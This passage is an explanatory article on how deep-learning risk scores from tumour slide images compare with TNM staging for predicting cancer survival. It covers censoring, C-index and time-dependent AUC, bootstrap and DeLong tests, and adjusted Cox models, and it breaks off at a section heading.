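# Deep-learning pathology risk scores versus tumour staging for survival prediction, and how to validate them externally

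## Tumour stage, slide-based risk scores and what it means to outperform

Cancer staging classifies a tumour by how far it has spread at diagnosis. Doctors stage most solid tumours with the TNM system, and they use the stage to plan treatment and estimate a patient's chance of survival. Pathologists also examine thin slices of the tumour under a microscope. Researchers have trained deep-learning models on digital scans of those slices, and some of these models produce a pathology risk score, which is higher for patients with a worse predicted outcome. Many papers report that such a score predicts survival better than stage does. That claim can mean several things, and papers often don't state precisely which one the researchers tested.

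### What TNM stage records

The T category describes the primary tumour, by its size or by how deeply it has grown into the surrounding tissue. N describes cancer in the regional lymph nodes, and M indicates whether there are distant metastases. *The principles of cancer staging* (Brierley, Gospodarowicz and O'Sullivan, 2016) explains that doctors assign these categories twice. Clinical TNM is based on examination and imaging before treatment, and guides the choice of treatment. Pathological TNM is based on the tissue removed during surgery, and guides the choice of further (adjuvant) therapy. A biopsy is not enough for pathological TNM because it does not contain enough tissue to establish the highest T and N.

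Fixed rules then combine the three categories into stage groups. The British data sheet *Colon and rectum (ICD10 C18-C20)* gives the current rules for bowel cancer. Stage I is a shallow tumour (T1 or T2) with clear nodes, and stage II is a deeper one (T3 or T4) with clear nodes. A tumour with affected nodes is stage III unless it has distant metastases, which make any tumour stage IV.

The Union for International Cancer Control (UICC), which maintains the TNM staging system, lists several uses for it besides prognosis on its page *TNM Classification of Malignant Tumours*. These are treatment planning, evaluation of treatment results, exchange of information between hospitals, research, and cancer control through registries. According to *Global Consultation on Cancer Staging*, TNM was originally intended to quantify the anatomical burden of a cancer, and it became synonymous with prognosis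 later because extent and outcome were so reliably linked. Brierley and his co-authors want to keep stage anatomical. They would put grade (how abnormal the tumour looks under the microscope) and molecular features on a separate axis, and use the term "prognostic group" for a classification that combines all of these. A model that predicts survival better than stage has therefore outperformed a classification that deliberately leaves out much of what doctors already know about a patient's outlook.

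Survival varies widely within a single stage. In *Current treatment and surveillance modalities are not sufficient for advanced stage III colon cancer*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2021) followed 1,011 stage III patients at a hospital in Guangzhou. Five-year survival was 96.1% in stage IIIA, 80.1% in IIIB and 48.2% in IIIC. Stage IV patients at the same hospital whose metastases doctors had removed or destroyed had a higher rate than the IIIC group, at 59.5%.

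Bowel cancer stage groups are not in order of survival. Pan, Kakavand and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Examination of the Changes Proposed by the AJCCCCEP*, staged 4,257 patients in Sydney by the eighth edition of the American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC) system. Five-year survival was 87.3% in stage IIIA, 82.7% in stage I and 55.3% in stage IIC, which has no affected nodes. They attribute this order to the grouping giving too much weight to a few positive nodes and too little to depth of invasion. A slide-based score could therefore beat the stage groups simply by tracking depth, which the pathologist has already recorded as T. Comparing the score with the separate T and N categories rules out a win based on depth alone.

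Stage definitions also change over time and differ between organisations. UICC published its ninth edition in 2025, and the Royal College of Pathologists' *Recommendation for the Working Group on Cancer Services* (2025) adopted it for most cancers in the UK from January 2026 and advised that every report name the version and edition. For bowel cancer, the AJCC expert panel proposed different stage groups from UICC's. A T1 tumour with one positive node, which is stage IIIA under UICC, would be stage IIB under the panel's scheme.

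### From a glass slide to a number

After surgery, a laboratory cuts thin sections from the tumour and stains them with haematoxylin and eosin, dyes that colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. A scanner turns each glass slide into a whole-slide image, often at about 0.25 micrometres per pixel. Staining recipes and scanners differ between hospitals, so the colours in the images differ too. In *Deep learning from routine histology improves risk stratification for biochemical recurrence*, Grisi, Faryna and colleagues (2026) used prostate slides from five cohorts, and the four single-source cohorts were each scanned with a different make of scanner.

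The images are too large to process whole, so software discards the empty background and cuts the rest into tiles. Tile size is not standardised. Höhn, Krieghoff-Henning and colleagues (2023), in *Colorectal cancer risk stratification on histological slides based on survival curves*, used squares 113 micrometres wide. Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, used squares 256 micrometres wide, which cover about five times the area. Some teams also filter by tissue type. Höhn's group used a classifier to sort tiles into nine types, then tested tumour alone, stroma (the supporting tissue) alone and various mixtures, while Grisi's group kept all the tissue, including benign tissue.

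A pretrained network then converts each tile into a list of numbers, its features. Today this is usually a pathology foundation model, a large network trained without labels on huge slide collections (3.1 million slides for Virchow2). The network's weights stay frozen because a graphics processor cannot hold thousands of tiles while updating a large network. The features are therefore general descriptions of tissue that have not been tuned to survival.

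One patient now has thousands of feature lists and a single outcome. Attention pooling merges the lists into one by a weighted average:

z = Σ aₖfₖ, with aₖ = exp(eₖ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ) and eₖ = wᵀ tanh(V fₖ)

Here fₖ is the feature list of tile k, aₖ is its weight, and training sets the values of w and V. The weights of a patient's tiles sum to one, so a small region can dominate the average if its features were associated with poor outcomes in the training patients. Pathologists don't have to mark which tiles matter. Many recent systems instead use a transformer, a network that also relates tiles to one another, but the gain seems small. Across 31 prediction tasks, Neidlinger's group found an average difference of 0.01 in AUROC, the area under the ROC curve.

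The last choice is the training target. A simple option is a yes/no label, such as death within five years. A survival loss instead uses the time of the event. The classic version comes from the Cox model and compares patients within each training batch, which is impractical when memory allows only one patient at a time. Grisi's group therefore divided follow-up into four intervals and had the network output a hazard for each, the probability of relapse in that interval for a patient who has reached it without one. A patient who relapsed in the third interval contributes (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)h₃ to the likelihood. A patient whose follow-up ended in that interval without relapse contributes (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃). This slightly overstates how long the patient is known to have been relapse-free, since follow-up may have ended at the start of the interval. Training aims to maximise the product of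 these terms over all patients.

Höhn's team trained 40 models with the survival loss and 40 without it, and found no systematic difference in the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a predictor ranks correctly. The survival models had in effect learned a roughly constant risk over the five years, so the survival loss had little extra detail to use.

A slide of the primary tumour does not show the lymph nodes. Neidlinger's group trained models to predict from the tumour slide whether patients with colorectal, stomach or breast cancer had node metastases, and whether those with colorectal or stomach cancer had distant metastases. The best of the 19 foundation models averaged an AUROC of 0.63 in external cohorts (0.5 is chance), so the slide contains only weak information about spread. Stage and slide-based risk scores draw on partly different information, which is a reason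 to expect more from combining them than from replacing one with the other. The score may well overlap more with grade, which pathologists read from the same slides.

### Outcomes, censoring and cohorts

Overall survival counts deaths from any cause, while cancer-specific survival counts only deaths from the cancer. Relapse-free and disease-free survival count the cancer's return, but their definitions vary, mainly in whether death without relapse is also an event.

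The choice of endpoint can change the results substantially. *Impact of Age and Comorbidity on Multimodal Management and Survival* reported five-year overall survival of 71.5% among colon cancer patients with a low score on an index of age and other illnesses, and 49.8% among those with a high score. Five-year disease-free survival, in stages I to III, was 78.3% and 80.1%, respectively. The sicker group's disease-free survival was so far above its overall survival that deaths without relapse were almost certainly not counted. Age and heart disease leave little mark on a tumour slide, so a score that predicts relapse well may look mediocre against overall survival in an elderly cohort.

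Most prostate cancer patients live for many years after surgery, so researchers often use biochemical recurrence, a rise in the blood protein PSA after removal of the prostate, as the outcome. Three of Grisi's test cohorts defined recurrence as two consecutive PSA readings of at least 0.2 ng/mL, whereas the Cologne cohort counted a single reading of 0.1 ng/mL.

For any endpoint, some patients leave the study or reach its end before the event happens. These patients are censored, meaning their event time is known only to be later than their last contact. Excluding them badly distorts the result. Höhn's group took 610 bowel cancer patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of mostly American tumours. Of these, 73% were censored within five years, and 70% of the rest had died. Analysing only the uncensored patients would put five-year mortality at 70%, but the recorded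 deaths amount to about 19% of the whole group. The true figure lies between the two, and survival methods are used to estimate it.

A model's measured performance also depends on which patients it is tested on. Developers fit a model on a development cohort. Internal validation tests it on patients from the same source, either by holding some back or by cross-validation, which rotates the held-back group. External validation tests the model, unchanged, on patients from places or periods not used in development. One of Grisi's models, built only on slides from Nijmegen with a small prostate-specific feature extractor called Prost40M, had a C-index of 0.712 in cross-validation and 0.646 in held-back patients from the same hospital. In patients from Brazil, its C-index was 0.496, no better than chance.

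Leakage can make a cohort less external than it looks. Several public feature extractors had TCGA slides in their pretraining data, so Höhn's group marked those for which TCGA was no longer a purely external test. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) uses a stricter design, though it concerns a grading model, not a survival score. The researchers fixed the protocol and analysis plan before running the existing model on slides from a Swedish national register that had not been used in its development.

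### Three claims inside "outperforms"

In the most literal sense, outperforming stage means that the score ranks patients better than stage alone. To show this, researchers have to compute both predictors for the same patients and the same endpoint, preferably in an external cohort, and report the difference in C-index or time-dependent AUC with its uncertainty. They should also say which edition of the staging system they used and how finely they divided the stages. Stage alone ranks patients only moderately well. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a C-index of 0.668 for overall survival with the eighth edition in 1,251 patients with stage I to III colon cancer (*Improved prognostic stratification of the revised ninth edition*).

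A clinicopathological model, which combines stage with other routine facts, is harder to outperform than stage alone, so outperforming it is a different result. Grisi's study illustrates the difference by using CAPRA-S as its comparator, a 12-point score that adds up PSA, grade, surgical margins, local spread and lymph nodes. The table gives C-indices for the version of the slide score, trained on Nijmegen and TCGA patients, that had the best average result when combined with CAPRA-S. The last column gives its hazard ratio after adjustment for CAPRA-S.

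| Test cohort | CAPRA-S alone | Slide score alone | Both together | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijmegen, held-back patients | 0.725 | 0.760 | 0.788 | 1.80 |
| United States | 0.761 | 0.711 | 0.779 | 1.32 |
| Belo Horizonte | 0.772 | 0.700 | 0.788 | 1.21 |
| Cologne | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.749 | 1.31 |

Used on its own, the slide score outperformed CAPRA-S only in 100 patients from the hospital that supplied most of the training data. In the three outside cohorts it did worse than CAPRA-S, as did the versions built on the other three feature extractors. Höhn's bowel cancer models also did worse than a clinical model of age and TNM categories, which reached 0.72, 0.70 and 0.65 among higher-risk patients in the three external cohorts, compared with 0.64, 0.60 and 0.55 for the image-based predictions.

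A score that predicts less well than stage on its own may still add to stage and the other routine variables. *GD-MIL* (2026), a paper on predicting prostate cancer recurrence, treats whether it does so as the clinically relevant question. Answering it requires comparing a model of the routine variables with the same model plus the score, in patients whose data were not used to fit either model. A significant hazard ratio is weaker evidence. In Cologne, the adjusted hazard ratio of 1.31 was statistically significant, but the C-index rose only from 0.747 to 0.749.

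A further problem with the "both together" column is that Grisi's group fitted the combination separately in each test cohort and measured it on the same patients, which tends to exaggerate the benefit of any added variable. For example, one of the other versions of the score had an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.89 in Belo Horizonte, meaning that higher scores went, if anything, with fewer relapses, yet the combined C-index still rose from 0.772 to 0.775. The comparator may also have been weakened, because where records lacked margin status the researchers assumed positive margins for every tumour of T3 or above. The gains of 0.016 to 0.018 in the American and Brazilian cohorts may well be real, but they are probably somewhat smaller than they appear. Höhn's group instead fitted its combined models on the training patients. Across eight comparisons, the C-index rose in four, stayed the same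 in three and fell in one, and none of the rises was statistically significant.

The most demanding claim is that using the score leads to better decisions. Doctors already use stage to guide treatment. In bowel cancer, according to Sun's group, stage III patients routinely receive chemotherapy after surgery, while doctors decide case by case in stage II. A score improves on that only if it changes the treatment of some patients and they fare better as a result. Besides a ranking of patients by risk, doctors need an absolute risk that matches what happens (calibration) and a cut-off that holds in their own hospital. Höhn's models needed strong recalibration in two of the three external cohorts, and the team found no threshold that suited all of them.

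Even a perfectly calibrated survival forecast does not show whether treatment will work. A patient at high risk of relapse may have a tumour that does not respond to chemotherapy, and Sun's group warns that the new stage groups also predict survival but not response to therapy. A net benefit analysis can use cohort data to estimate whether a decision rule would do more good than harm at an assumed treatment threshold. Researchers need tissue from trials that randomised the treatment to show that it works better in the patients the score selects, and a prospective trial of care with and without the score to show that patients do better when their doctors have it.

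## Comparing rankings with the concordance index, time-dependent ROC curves and bootstrap tests

To show that a slide-based score ranks patients better than stage, researchers take pairs of patients with different outcomes and count how often each predictor assigns the higher risk to the patient who did worse. The concordance index and the time-dependent AUC both work this way, but they use different pairs. For either measure, researchers must decide how to handle patients whose follow-up ended early and patients who share a stage. These decisions can change the result by as much as the score's reported advantage over stage.

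### The concordance index

Suppose patient A dies after one year, B leaves the study alive after two, C dies after three and D is still alive after five. A died first, so the order of all three pairs that include A is known. The order of C and D is also known, because C died while D was still alive. We don't know whether B outlived C or D, so only four of the six pairs are comparable. If a model gave risk scores of 0.8 to A, 0.3 to B, 0.4 to C and 0.6 to D, it ranked A correctly against the other three but wrongly gave D a higher risk than C. It ranked three of the four comparable pairs correctly, so its C-index is 3/4, or 0.75.

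This is Harrell's version, the most common one. In general:

C = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × pairs with equal predictions) / (all comparable pairs)

Pairs of low-risk patients are especially likely to drop out, because both patients will often finish the study without an event (White and Rapsomaniki, 2014, *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data*). Uno, Cai and colleagues (2009) showed in *On the C-Statistics for Evaluating Overall Adequacy of Risk Prediction Procedures* that Harrell's index therefore depends on when patients left follow-up, even in a very large sample. Two hospitals with identical patients could get different C-indices for the same score just because one followed its patients for longer.

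Uno's version corrects for this with weights. A pair is comparable only if both patients are still under observation when the first of them has the event. If G(t) is the probability that a patient's follow-up lasts beyond time t, both are still under observation with probability G(t)², so a pair whose first event comes at time t gets a weight of 1/G(t)². When half the patients have left by the time of a death, only a quarter of the pairs remain, and each counts four times. Late in a study the weights become very large and are estimated from few patients, so Uno's index counts only pairs whose first event comes before a chosen time τ. In 3,087 participants of the Framingham heart study, Uno's index was very close to Harrell's 0.75 with τ at 8, 10 or 12 years. Most participants had less than 13 years of follow-up, and the standard error was markedly larger with τ at 14 years.

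The correction is often small. In a simulation with 70% censoring, *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* (2026) reports that a smoothed measure related to the C-index had a bias of 1.56% without weights and 0.31% with them. At a concordance of 0.70, a bias of 1.56% is about 0.01, which would hardly matter if two predictors differed widely but is five times the 0.002 that the slide score added to CAPRA-S in Cologne.

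The choice of software can change how models rank. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *The C-index Multiverse*, fitted five survival models to data from 1,937 breast cancer patients and scored each model with the C-index functions in common R and Python packages. DeepHit, a deep-learning model, consistently came first on a version that compares two patients' predicted survival curves at the time one of them dies. It came last on the Harrell and Uno versions. One package reports the larger of C and 1 − C, so a score that ranked patients backwards would look good.

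Slide models that predict a hazard for each interval of follow-up, such as Grisi's, output a whole survival curve, but Harrell's and Uno's versions of the C-index need one number per patient. Sierra's group suggests using the average survival time up to a fixed horizon. When they used that summary and truncated the C-index at ten years, Harrell's and Uno's estimates were largely similar. A paper that reports a C-index should therefore name the function, the summary and the horizon.

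### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC at a chosen time

The C-index combines the whole follow-up period in one number. Doctors often want to know about a fixed horizon, such as whether the patient will be alive in five years. For a predictor X with cut-off c, and with T as the time of death, the time-dependent versions of sensitivity and specificity are:

sensitivity(c, t) = P(X > c | T ≤ t)

specificity(c, t) = P(X ≤ c | T > t)

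Sensitivity is the share of patients who died by time t whom the predictor places above the cut-off. Specificity is the share of those still alive at t whom it places at or below the cut-off. Statisticians call this definition cumulative/dynamic, because deaths accumulate up to t while the group of survivors changes with t. There are other definitions, but Kamarudin, Cox and Kolamunnage-Dona (2017), in *Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research*, consider this one the most clinically relevant. Plotting sensitivity against one minus specificity for every cut-off gives the ROC curve at time t. The area under it is again a share of pairs:

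AUC(t) = P(Xᵢ > Xⱼ | Tᵢ ≤ t, Tⱼ > t)

Here patient i has died by time t and patient j has not.

In a hypothetical cohort of 100 patients with known five-year outcomes, 20 die within five years. Five of the deaths are among the 50 patients with stage II tumours and 15 are among the 50 with stage III. With the cut-off between the two stages, sensitivity is 15/20 = 0.75 and specificity is 45/80 = 0.5625. Because stage has only two levels here, it has only one useful cut-off, and its AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, 0.656.

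Counting pairs gives the same answer. Pairing each of the 20 patients who died with each of the 80 survivors gives 1,600 pairs. Stage ranks 15 × 45 = 675 of them correctly and 5 × 35 = 175 wrongly. The other 750 pairs are tied on stage and count as half each, so the result is (675 + 375)/1,600 = 0.656.

The C-index compares a patient who dies in year one with a patient who dies in year four, but the five-year AUC doesn't, because both have died by year five. A score that distinguishes early deaths from later ones well can therefore beat stage on the C-index but not on the five-year AUC. Sierra's group also warns against computing a C-index from predicted five-year risks, because the model with the correct risks might not get the highest value.

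Deaths from other causes also complicate the comparison when the endpoint is relapse or cancer death. Blanche, Dartigues and Jacqmin-Gadda, in *Estimating and comparing time-dependent areas under receiver operating characteristic curves*, describe two versions of specificity that treat these deaths differently. If the endpoint is relapse and a patient dies of a heart attack without relapsing, one version leaves the patient out of the comparison group, and the other counts them as a patient who did not relapse. A comparison of the risk score with stage has to use the same version for both.

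### Patients who leave before the chosen time

Real cohorts lose patients before five years, and dropping them to run an ordinary ROC analysis on the rest can bias the result. For example, suppose the invented cohort is doubled to 200 patients, stage predicts early deaths well and later ones poorly, and half of the patients alive at three years then leave the study, regardless of stage.

| | Deaths in years 1–3 | Deaths in years 4–5 | Alive at five years |
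|---|---|---|---|
| Stage II, complete follow-up | 2 | 8 | 90 |
| Stage III, complete follow-up | 22 | 8 | 70 |
| Stage II, after half leave | 2 | 4 | 45 |
| Stage III, after half leave | 22 | 4 | 35 |

With complete follow-up, 30 of the 40 deaths are in stage III, so sensitivity is 0.75 and the AUC is 0.656, as before. After the losses, the researchers see 32 deaths, 26 of them in stage III, so sensitivity rises to 0.81. Specificity stays at 0.56 because the survivors lost to follow-up were a representative sample of all survivors. The AUC rises to 0.688, which is 0.03 too high.

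The shortcut keeps every early death but only half of the later ones. Stage predicted the early deaths well, so the shortcut makes stage look better than it is. Assuming that the patients who left the study survived doesn't solve the problem either, and gives 0.686.

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights restore the balance. Each observed death gets a weight of 1/G(Tᵢ), where Tᵢ is the time of that death, and sensitivity becomes a weighted share:

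sensitivity(c, t) = Σ 1(Xᵢ > c)/G(Tᵢ) ÷ Σ 1/G(Tᵢ), summed over the deaths observed by time t

The expression 1(Xᵢ > c) equals one if patient i is above the cut-off c and zero otherwise. In the example, every patient was under observation for the first three years, so early deaths have a weight of 1. Only half were observed after that, so each later death has a weight of 2 because it counts for itself and one unrecorded death. The weighted number of deaths is 22 + 8 = 30 in stage III and 2 + 8 = 10 in stage II. Sensitivity is again 0.75, and the AUC is 0.656.

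The bias would go the other way for a predictor that did better on later deaths. So the errors need not cancel when researchers drop the same patients for both the slide score and stage. Dropping them may make one predictor look better and the other look worse.

Simple weights also assume that leaving the study is unrelated to the predictor. That assumption fails if, for example, the hospital follows stage III patients more closely than stage II. Kamarudin's group describes a version in which G also depends on the predictor, which can handle such cases.

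A recent lung cancer paper shows how much the handling of follow-up can affect results. In *Externally validated explainable machine learning for postoperative recurrence prediction in early-stage NSCLC*, Kemik, Gören and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) on routine clinical data, without slide images. The study included 723 patients and 52 recurrences. In the main analysis, they counted anyone without a recorded recurrence as recurrence-free, however short the follow-up. The forest's average AUC in cross-validation was 0.70, against 0.64 for a model using only T and N.

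When the same group accounted for censoring by using six survival models with a three-year horizon, AUCs fell to between 0.54 and 0.63. The model using only T and N did about as well as two of the models with more variables. The lead over stage seen in the main analysis did not appear here, although this analysis suited the data better. Censoring may explain only part of the drop in AUC, because the survival analysis also used different algorithms and left out eight recurrences without reliable dates.

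### Ties and the coding of stage

A continuous slide score almost never gives two patients the same value, but many patients share a stage. Suppose that, for the same 100 patients with complete follow-up and the same outcomes, the pathology reports also allow researchers to split stage III into two substages, one with 3 deaths among 20 patients and the other with 12 among 30.

| Coding of stage | Pairs ranked correctly | Tied pairs | Pairs ranked wrongly | AUC |
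|---|---|---|---|---|
| II, III | 675 | 750 | 175 | 0.656 |
| II, IIIa, IIIb | 879 | 492 | 229 | 0.703 |

A slide score with an AUC of 0.68 does better than the coarse coding and worse than the finer one, so a paper could truthfully report either that the score outperforms staging or that staging outperforms the score. The finer coding has a higher AUC here because the substages differ in risk. If the 15 deaths had occurred at the same rate in both groups, with 6 among the 20 patients and 9 among the 30, the AUC would have stayed at 0.656.

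A tied pair gets half credit, which is what a coin toss would earn on average. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) use the same rule for the ordinary AUC and show that coarse categories lower the area. For 109 brain scans that a reader rated on a five-point scale, the area was 0.893 when they counted pairs and 0.911 when they fitted a smooth curve to the same ratings.

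The penalty that stage incurs for ties is partly justified. A doctor who knows only that two patients are in stage III cannot tell which is at higher risk, and a score that separates them offers something new. But even a little information about tied pairs can raise the concordance index. A score that agreed with the coarse coding on every pair from different stages would reach 0.68 by ranking just 55% of the tied pairs correctly, and tumour depth alone might be enough for that. This is another reason to compare the deep-learning score with separate T and N categories.

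If doctors will see only "high risk" or "low risk", the AUC of the continuous score overstates how well the label they see separates patients by survival, so the two-group version is the right one to compare with stage.

Software settings for ties can have an even larger effect. Most of the packages that Sierra's group examined let the user choose whether tied predictions earn half credit. With no credit, the coarse coding in the example gets 675/1,600 = 0.42, which looks worse than chance. Excluding tied pairs raises it to 675/850 = 0.79, which easily beats the slide score. These settings barely change the result for a continuous score, which has hardly any ties.

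The order of the stage categories matters too. Pan's group in Sydney found much worse survival in stage IIC than in stage IIIA, so if the stages are coded in their official order, many pairs with one patient from each of these stages count as errors. Researchers could instead take the order from a Cox model, but they should fit it on the development patients, because an order learned from the test patients would bias the comparison in favour of staging.

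### The paired bootstrap test

Researchers have to measure the slide score and tumour stage in the same patients, because the C-index depends on how varied the cohort is. White and Rapsomaniki applied one cardiovascular risk model to 82 studies with 349,137 participants. Studies with a wider spread of ages tended to have substantially higher C-indices, but this pattern disappeared after they adjusted for age. Stage will likewise have a higher C-index in a cohort that runs from stage I to stage IV than in one that is mostly stage II. The C-index of 0.668 that Sun's group measured for stage in colon cancer is therefore not a valid benchmark for a slide score tested in a different cohort.

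Even in the same patients, a small cohort leaves a lot of uncertainty. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error of an AUC, which they write as θ, with n₁ events and n₀ non-events:

SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ is the probability that two random patients with the event both rank above one without it. Q₂ is the probability that one patient with the event ranks above two without it. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ by θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ by 2θ²/(1 + θ), where θ is the AUC. For an AUC of 0.70 with 20 events and 80 non-events, the standard error is 0.07 and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.56 to 0.84. Ten times as many non-events would only reduce the standard error to 0.066, because the small number of events limits precision.

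What matters for the claim is the uncertainty of the difference between the two AUCs. The paired bootstrap estimates it as follows:

1. Fix the slide score and the stage of every patient in the test cohort.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from these patients, at random and with replacement. Some patients appear several times and others not at all. Each patient's score, stage, follow-up time and outcome stay together.
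3. Recompute the censoring weights and both AUCs in the new sample.
4. Subtract the AUC of stage from the AUC of the score and record the difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times.
6. Sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form the confidence interval.

If the 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. The bootstrap has to resample patients rather than slides, because a patient with three slides would otherwise count as three independent people and the interval would be too narrow.

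The pairing in step 3 makes the test more precise. A sample that happens to contain many easy cases raises both AUCs, and much of that luck cancels in the difference. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) made the same point for ordinary AUCs, where the correlation r between the two areas reduces the uncertainty of their difference:

SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

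In the cohort of 100, both standard errors are about 0.07. The standard error of the difference would be 0.10 if the two estimates were uncorrelated, and it is 0.07 with a correlation of 0.5. Using 0.07, the score's lead of 0.024 over the coarse coding has an interval from about −0.11 to 0.16. The cohort is far too small to show which predictor is better, and even a lead of 0.10 would not be significant. Hanley and McNeil calculated that distinguishing an AUC of 0.70 from one of 0.75 takes 652 events and 652 non-events for each predictor when the two are measured in separate patients. Paired designs need fewer.

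Separate confidence intervals for the two predictors do not replace a test of the difference between them. Kemik's group also tested its model on 50 patients from another centre, 25 with and 25 without a recurrence. The model's AUC was 0.68 (0.53 to 0.83), against 0.53 (0.38 to 0.69) for T and N stage alone. The group gave no interval for the difference and presented it as descriptive only, which is the right way to read it.

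### An example from pancreatic cancer

The PANAMA score is a points system, involving no AI, for patients who had chemotherapy and then surgery for pancreatic cancer. Patients get 0 to 8 points based on tumour size, number of affected lymph nodes, surgical margin and the blood marker CA19-9. In *Validation of the PANAMA Score for Survival and Benefit of Adjuvant Therapy*, Rompen, Stoop and colleagues (2025) compared the score with the eighth edition of the AJCC stage in 383 patients from European hospitals, using censoring-weighted AUCs for survival at each year and 1,000 bootstrap samples.

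At three years the AUC was 0.66 (0.59 to 0.73) for PANAMA and 0.64 (0.57 to 0.71) for stage (P = 0.579). The differences at one, two, four and five years were not significant either, and both systems had a C-index of 0.60. PANAMA did separate its low-, intermediate- and high-risk groups, with median survival of 48.5, 27.6 and 22.3 months. A score can therefore divide patients into groups with clearly different survival without ranking them measurably better than stage does. Papers on slide scores often present survival curves for high- and low-risk groups, but those curves alone don't show that a score outperforms stage.

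The intervals are wide enough that either system could have a true advantage of several hundredths, so the result does not prove that the two are equally good. The later comparisons also depend heavily on the weights. Median follow-up among patients still alive was 30.2 months, so more than half of them had not reached three years. Three quarters had less than 40 months of follow-up, which leaves few survivors for estimating the five-year AUC.

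### DeLong's test

DeLong's test serves the same purpose but uses a formula instead of resampling. For each patient who died, the analyst calculates the share of survivors whom the predictor ranks lower, counting ties as half. In the cohort of 100, that share is 0.78 for a death in stage III and 0.28 for a death in stage II, and the average over all 20 deaths is the AUC, 0.656. For each survivor, the analyst calculates the matching share of deaths that rank higher. These shares are called placement values, and their spread determines the standard error.

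Here the standard error is 0.057, lower than the 0.07 from Hanley and McNeil's formula, which assumes a predictor without ties. To compare two predictors, the test also uses the covariance between each patient's two placement values, so it accounts for the pairing, as the bootstrap does. *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* notes that the placement method needs no specialised software.

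When researchers know every patient's status at five years, DeLong's test and the paired bootstrap usually agree closely. But the standard DeLong test cannot handle a patient who left the study after two years. An analyst who uses it on a censored cohort has to drop such patients or count them as survivors, and both choices distort the AUC. *EASIX for Long-Term Prognostication in Hospitalized Heart Failure with Preserved Ejection Fraction* (2026), a study of blood-based risk indices, handles this sensibly by using censoring-weighted AUCs at one, three and five years to allow for unequal follow-up, and reporting DeLong tests on ordinary ROC curves as a complement.

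A formula-based test can also compare two weighted AUCs from the same patients when data are censored, using a function documented in *Package 'timeROC'* (Blanche, 2019). The function works only with the simple weights, so using it to compare a slide score with stage assumes that neither predictor affects who leaves the study. A bootstrap can recompute more elaborate weights in every sample, but it takes more computing time.

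### What a significant difference leaves open

These tests all treat the slide score as fixed, so they measure how much the result would vary with a different sample of patients, but not how much it would vary if the developers retrained the network. Two training runs on the same data can give different scores because the starting weights and the order of the slides differ. In Sierra's breast cancer data, the ranking of the five models changed from one cross-validation fold to the next.

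If a company has frozen one model and wants to sell it, the relevant uncertainty is about that model. Researchers who claim that their training method produces scores that outperform stage have to train several models and report how much the results vary, as Höhn's group did with its 80 models.

Bootstrap samples also contain only patients from the original cohort. If those patients all came from one hospital with one scanner, resampling cannot show how the model would perform on slides stained by another laboratory. Grisi's Prost40M model fell to chance level in Brazil, and confidence intervals calculated from the Nijmegen patients would not have shown that this could happen.

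If the test set includes several hospitals, researchers can resample whole hospitals instead of single patients to capture some of the variation between hospitals. Four or five hospitals are too few for a reliable interval, so showing the difference in performance between score and stage at each hospital is more informative.

Testing at many time points also raises the chance of a false positive. If two predictors are equally good, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result. AUCs at neighbouring years rely on many of the same deaths, so the true figure is lower, but it is still above 5%. Blanche's function can adjust the P values for the number of time points, but only if the user asks for it. The package can also draw a confidence band that covers the whole AUC curve. The simplest protection is to choose one horizon before looking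 at the results. If a paper reports a better AUC at three years and gives no reason for choosing that horizon, readers should look for the results at other years.

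## Testing added value with adjusted Cox models, calibration and net benefit

Most papers on slide scores use an adjusted Cox model to test whether the score adds prognostic information to stage, and call a statistically significant score an "independent prognostic factor". Statistical significance here means only that patients with the same stage but different scores tended to have different outcomes. Researchers need other analyses to find out how much the predictions improve, whether the predicted risks are accurate and whether treatment decisions would get better.

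### Stage and score in one Cox model

The Cox model describes each patient's hazard, the rate at which the event happens at time t among patients who have not yet had it. For patients in stages I to III with a slide score, it is:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₂·II + β₃·III + γ·score)

The terms II and III each equal one for patients in that stage and zero for everyone else. The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the hazard for a stage I patient with a score of zero. The sum in brackets is the patient's prognostic index. If two patients have the same stage and their scores differ by one unit, their hazards differ by a factor of exp(γ), the adjusted hazard ratio.

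The Wald test divides the estimate of γ by its standard error, and a result above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. *Development of an alkaliptosis-related lncRNA risk model and immunotherapy target analysis* reports a hazard ratio of 1.229 (95% confidence interval 1.143 to 1.323) for an RNA-based risk score in lung cancer, from a Cox model that included stage. The logarithm of 1.229 is 0.206 and the interval implies a standard error of 0.037, so the Wald statistic is about 5.5 and chance is a very unlikely explanation. The score was an independent prognostic factor, but it predicted survival less well than stage, with an AUC of 0.659 compared with 0.708.

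Comparing the two hazard ratios would not show which predictor is better either, because the size of a hazard ratio depends on its unit. Suppose a normally distributed score has a hazard ratio of 1.30 per standard deviation. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the same score has a hazard ratio of 1.02 per point. Comparing patients above and below the median gives a ratio of about 1.5, and comparing the top quarter with the bottom quarter gives almost 2. If a paper reports "HR 2.0" without the unit, readers cannot tell how strong the association is.

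### How an adjusted hazard ratio can mislead

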